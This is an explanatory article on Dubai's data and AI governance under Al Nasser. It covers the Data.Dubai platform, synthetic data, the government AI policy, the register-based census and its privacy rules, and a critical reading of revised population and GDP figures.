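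In September 2024 Digital Dubai awarded the contract for a Dubai Data and AI Platform to Moro Hub, part of the digital arm of DEWA, the electricity and water authority. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai announces Dubai Data and AI Platform* describes a single gateway to the emirate's official data and statistics. The agreement included merging older sites, such as Dubai Pulse and the Statistics Center's portal, and Moro Hub was to run the platform on its own cloud. Al Nasser called it a continuation of Dubai Pulse, which dated from 2017.

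The result appears to be Data.Dubai, a site where the public, businesses and researchers can find datasets, official statistics and dashboards. According to Digital Dubai, government bodies and authorised partners can also use it to exchange data.

The 2024 plan allowed departments to work with synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. Digital Dubai had introduced a framework for this in 2022 to support machine learning while protecting privacy, according to an undated press release on Zawya.

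A hospital might want a software company to build a system that predicts how long patients will stay. Deleting names from its files isn't enough to protect patients' identities, because a birth date, a nationality and a rare illness can together identify someone. The hospital can instead fit a statistical model to the files that captures how age, illness and length of stay vary together. The model then generates records of invented patients with similar patterns, and the company trains its system on those without seeing a real file.

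This doesn't guarantee privacy. A model that fits the real files too closely may reproduce an unusual patient's record almost exactly. If the fit is too loose, the model loses the patterns that made the data useful. The platform announcement doesn't describe any test for either problem.

### The AI policy and the Berlin remarks

Digital Dubai and the Dubai Future Foundation announced an AI Policy for Government Entities in April 2025. The official summary, in Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025), describes a single governance framework for all departments, with four principles: explainability, human-centricity, interoperability (systems that can work together) and "proactive regulation".

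Al Nasser discussed the policy a month later at GITEX Europe, a technology exhibition in Berlin. "For each policy we have an expiry date," he said, according to Arabian Business' *‘This journey didn’t start today’*. He said that the government had to renew its policies to keep them relevant, that every organisation needs a governance framework for AI, and that experiments need a safe environment. He distinguished these experiments, which prepare for the future, from uses of AI that improve productivity now.

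The official summary doesn't mention expiry dates or safe environments for experiments, so the evidence for both is Al Nasser's own description. He also goes further than the summary by calling for a framework in each organisation rather than a single one, though the two are compatible if each department applies the common rules through its own procedures.

Expiry dates partly address his 2020 objection that it was too early to regulate AI. They require officials to review the rules, so a government can regulate early and limit the damage if the rules become outdated. But the benefit depends on how long each policy lasts and who reviews it, and Arabian Business reports neither.

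A year later, in April 2026, a government training programme included a track for chief AI officers on applying the policy, according to the Dubai Media Office.

### The Data Manual and the targets of 2026

The updated Dubai Data Manual, released in mid-2026, deals with the data that departments would feed into AI systems. It covers data quality, staff responsibilities and compliance, and combines mandatory standards with practical advice, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Digital Dubai Unveils Updated Data Manual To Standardize Government AI Readiness*. Departments use checklists to assess their own compliance.

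Self-assessment was also the main weakness of the Ethical AI Toolkit. The manual has stronger backing because its standards are mandatory and the committee of which Al Nasser is vice chairman can oversee how departments manage data.

Al Nasser said that the quality, governance and readiness of data "will define the strength of our digital future". He went further in July 2026, telling Al Bayan that AI can't produce accurate results or effective decisions without high-quality, integrated data. For example, if one department records a neighbourhood by name and another by number, a system that combines their files may treat it as two places. But good data isn't enough to make a system reliable, since a model can also produce wrong results from accurate records.

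In April 2026 Sheikh Hamdan reviewed several of the agency's data and AI projects. They include sandboxes, which are closed environments where departments can develop and test AI without putting live services or private data at risk. In Berlin, Al Nasser had called for this kind of safe environment. Another project is an "algorithm bank" of documented, ready-to-use machine-learning models.

Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai government entities to integrate* gives these targets for the projects:

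- add more than AED10 billion to GDP within two years of starting operation
- put Dubai among the top ten cities in a Government AI Readiness index
- support at least 80% of government policies and strategies with AI-supported data
- base all government performance on data
- improve the AI and analytics skills of all government leaders

The announcement gives no starting values or results for these aims. The GDP target will be especially hard to check, because statisticians would have to estimate how much the economy would have grown without the projects. Al Nasser's agency would also be assessing its own work, since it runs the projects and produces the GDP figures.

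### How the register-based census works

Dubai held seven traditional censuses between 1975 and 2005. In his October 2026 article for Al Bayan, Al Nasser asked why a government should request information from people again when it already has it and can access it securely. He cited Denmark, which relies heavily on administrative records, and Estonia, where the principle is to collect data only once.

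Executive Council Resolution No. 50 of 2024 created a unified population registry on the agency's digital platform. The registry is the emirate's "official and sole source" of population data, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues resolution on a unified Dubai population registry*. The agency had a live population dashboard by 2025. The Executive Council approved the wider census project, "Dubai Population Now", in July 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves AED18 billion in landmark projects*.

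First, government bodies and private data providers supply their records, described in the way the Data Manual requires. Gulf News' *New real-time census shows emirate added 332,000 residents in 2025* lists nine bodies that worked on the project:

- the General Directorate of Residency and Foreigners Affairs
- the Roads and Transport Authority
- DEWA
- the Dubai Health Authority
- Dubai Municipality
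- the Dubai Land Department
- the Knowledge and Human Development Authority, which regulates education
- the Department of Economy and Tourism
- the Dubai Government Human Resources Department

The list doesn't show which records each body contributes. A teacher who moves to Dubai with her daughter, for example, might appear in the residency directorate's visa records, DEWA's customer accounts and the health authority's files. The daughter might also appear in the education regulator's records.

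Next, the agency has to link those entries so that it counts the teacher only once. Register-based systems usually do this with a common identifier, such as a national identity number. When the identifier is missing, they compare names, birth dates and addresses, which can leave one person in the register twice or merge two people's records.

Statisticians must then determine who still lives in the city. If the teacher loses her job and flies home, her visa and electricity account may remain active for a while, so a register based only on visas would still count her. Border records would show that she had left, but statisticians would still need a rule for how long someone must be away to count as a non-resident.

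The official announcements don't explain how Dubai removes duplicate records or decides that someone has left. Both rules matter in a city where, at the end of 2024, 3.56 million of the 3.86 million residents then on record were not UAE citizens.

Finally, the agency adds up the residents and publishes totals through a population clock. It also uses AI to analyse population trends and forecast movements. According to Zawya's press release, the project has saved more than AED45 million and produced "accurate projections" to 2040. The release doesn't break down the savings, and it is too early to know whether the projections are accurate.

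In his article, Al Nasser explained that a register of home addresses is not enough for Dubai because many people live in other emirates and travel into the city to work. Transport and other services must therefore serve far more people than live there, so the agency also estimates how many people are present during the day.

The agency still needs its Labour Force Survey for information that administrative records don't capture well, such as whether an unemployed person is looking for work.

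### Privacy rules

Synthetic data can't replace real records in a census, because the agency has to link information about actual people. The 2024 resolution makes the agency responsible for protecting their privacy, setting levels of confidentiality and controlling access. The Electronic Security Center helps audit the platform's security, and data providers must report breaches promptly. The resolution leaves the protections for personal data in the Dubai Data Law and other laws unchanged.

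These rules mostly concern security and access within government. The announcement does not mention a right for residents to see or correct their entries, a limit on how long the agency may keep linked records, or review by an independent privacy body. Other UAE laws may provide some of these protections.

Published tables can also reveal personal information. If a table shows one resident of a certain age and nationality in a small district, neighbours may be able to identify that person. Abu Dhabi, which also counts its population from registers, rounds all its published census figures to a multiple of five to prevent this, according to its statistics office, SCAD. The Dubai announcements describe no equivalent rule.

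### Why the population figure jumped

Emirates 24|7's *Dubai's Peak-Time Population Hits 5.13 Million* (2025) reported the agency's earlier figure of 3,863,600 residents at the end of 2024. In July 2026 the agency announced a figure of 4.58 million for the end of 2025, and a rise of 332,000 over the year. The two totals differ by about 716,000, so more than half of the apparent increase did not come from growth during 2025.

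The rest came from a revision to the count for the end of 2024. Gulf News gives the new figure as 4.248 million, and Dubai.ae's *Dubai Fact Sheet* gives it as 4,248,200. The agency had therefore added 384,600 people, or about 10%, to its earlier count.

| | End of 2024, earlier figures | End of 2024, revised | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 3,863,600 | 4,248,200 | 4,580,000 |
| Others present at peak hours | 1,266,400 | not given | 1,812,000 |
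| Total at peak hours | 5,130,000 | not given | 6,392,000 |

The old series was still in use in 2025, when Gulf News' *Dubai records fastest population growth in its history, surpassing 4 million residents* reported that the official population clock had just passed 4 million. According to the revised series, Dubai had passed that mark before 2025 began.

The best available explanation is one sentence in TradeArabia's *Dubai's population tops 4.58m by 2025-end, records 7.5% growth*, which attributes the figures to the agency's "latest enhancements" to its methods and measurement tools. The article doesn't mention the earlier figure or give the effect of each change. The new register may include residents whom the old method missed, but a broader definition of "resident" or a failure to remove people who had left would also raise the total.

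The daytime figures aren't comparable either, because the earlier count of non-residents covered people who worked in Dubai but lived outside it, while the new one also includes tourists, students and shoppers.

Abu Dhabi has handled a similar revision more openly. It published a revised 2023 census figure of 3,847,585 under a stated revision policy, according to the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement. SCAD invites users to request the original results.

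The stated growth rate of 7.5% also looks wrong at first. Dividing the increase by the population at the start of the year gives 332,000 ÷ 4,248,000, or 7.8%. But demographers often use a continuous growth rate, which treats the population as growing at every moment instead of in one yearly step. The formula is the natural logarithm of the final population divided by the starting one:

ln(4.580 ÷ 4.248) = 0.075, or 7.5%

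Dividing the increase by the average of the two year-end populations also gives 7.5%. Gulf News reported the 2024 increase of more than 208,000 as 5.5%, which matches both methods, while simple division gives 5.7%. The agency probably used one of these two methods, and the 7.5% is not an error.

### The fall during the Iran war

The new system recorded a fall of about 61,000 residents in March 2026, at the height of the Iran war. The population fell 1.3% to 4.65 million, according to The National's *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war*. By the end of June it had recovered to 4.74 million, and it barely changed in July.

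A census every five or ten years would have missed both the fall and the recovery. The size of the fall is less certain, because it depends on how the agency counts residents who go abroad. If it counts them until their visas expire, its figures would still have included many people who had left for a few weeks.

The months before the fall are also puzzling. If the population was 4.65 million after falling by 61,000, it was about 4.71 million before. Dubai would then have gained around 130,000 residents in January and February, or 65,000 a month, compared with an average of 28,000 a month in 2025. The increase might reflect a seasonal peak, a real surge in arrivals or changes in the records.

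### How he presents the figures

In his comments on new statistics, Al Nasser usually explains the data and praises Dubai. In the July 2026 population release, he said population growth was "driven by" a 5.4% rise in real GDP, and linked it to a larger labour market and a better quality of life.

If the number of residents rose by 7.8% and output by 5.4%, output per resident fell by about 2%. This is a rough calculation, since commuters also contribute to GDP and the population figures are for the end of the year. But it shows that the population and the economy can both grow without the average resident being better off.

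He took a similar approach when the government announced GDP growth of 2.4% for the first quarter of 2026. He said the results showed the "tangible impact of sustained investment" in data, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai's GDP reaches AED232 billion in Q1 2026, recording 2.4% growth* (2026). His statement didn't mention that growth was less than half the 2025 rate, or that the quarter included the worst month of the war for the city's population. The release gives no evidence that better data raised growth.

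Statisticians also revised the GDP series in 2026 to reflect new surveys and administrative records, according to the release. The size of the revision isn't given, but it appears to be very large. Four quarters at AED232 billion would come to AED928 billion a year, while GDP for 2024 was AED541 billion in current prices, according to the Dubai.ae fact sheet. The reported growth since then explains only a small part of the difference.

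The 2.4% growth rate doesn't have this problem because both quarters come from the revised series. Finance produced AED30.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, or 13.4% of the economy, which implies a revised total of about AED227 billion.

More revisions may follow. In July 2026 the federal government approved a programme to rebuild the country's GDP series for 2010 to 2026, with 2024 as the common base year, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves National Programme for Developing Statistics System in UAE* (2026). Statisticians use the base year's prices to remove the effect of inflation. Al Nasser welcomed the programme as a step towards a more integrated national system.

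Outside statisticians would need more detail to judge the new figures. The population and GDP releases describe the methods as following international standards but cite no independent review. One useful check on the census would be to visit a random sample of homes and compare the people living there with the register. That would show how many residents the register misses and how many it counts after they have left.

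Al Nasser was still chief executive on 6 August 2026, according to The National. In an October article in Al Bayan, he referred to the agency's plans as "our" work. No news of a successor appears to have been published by early December, so he probably still holds the post.
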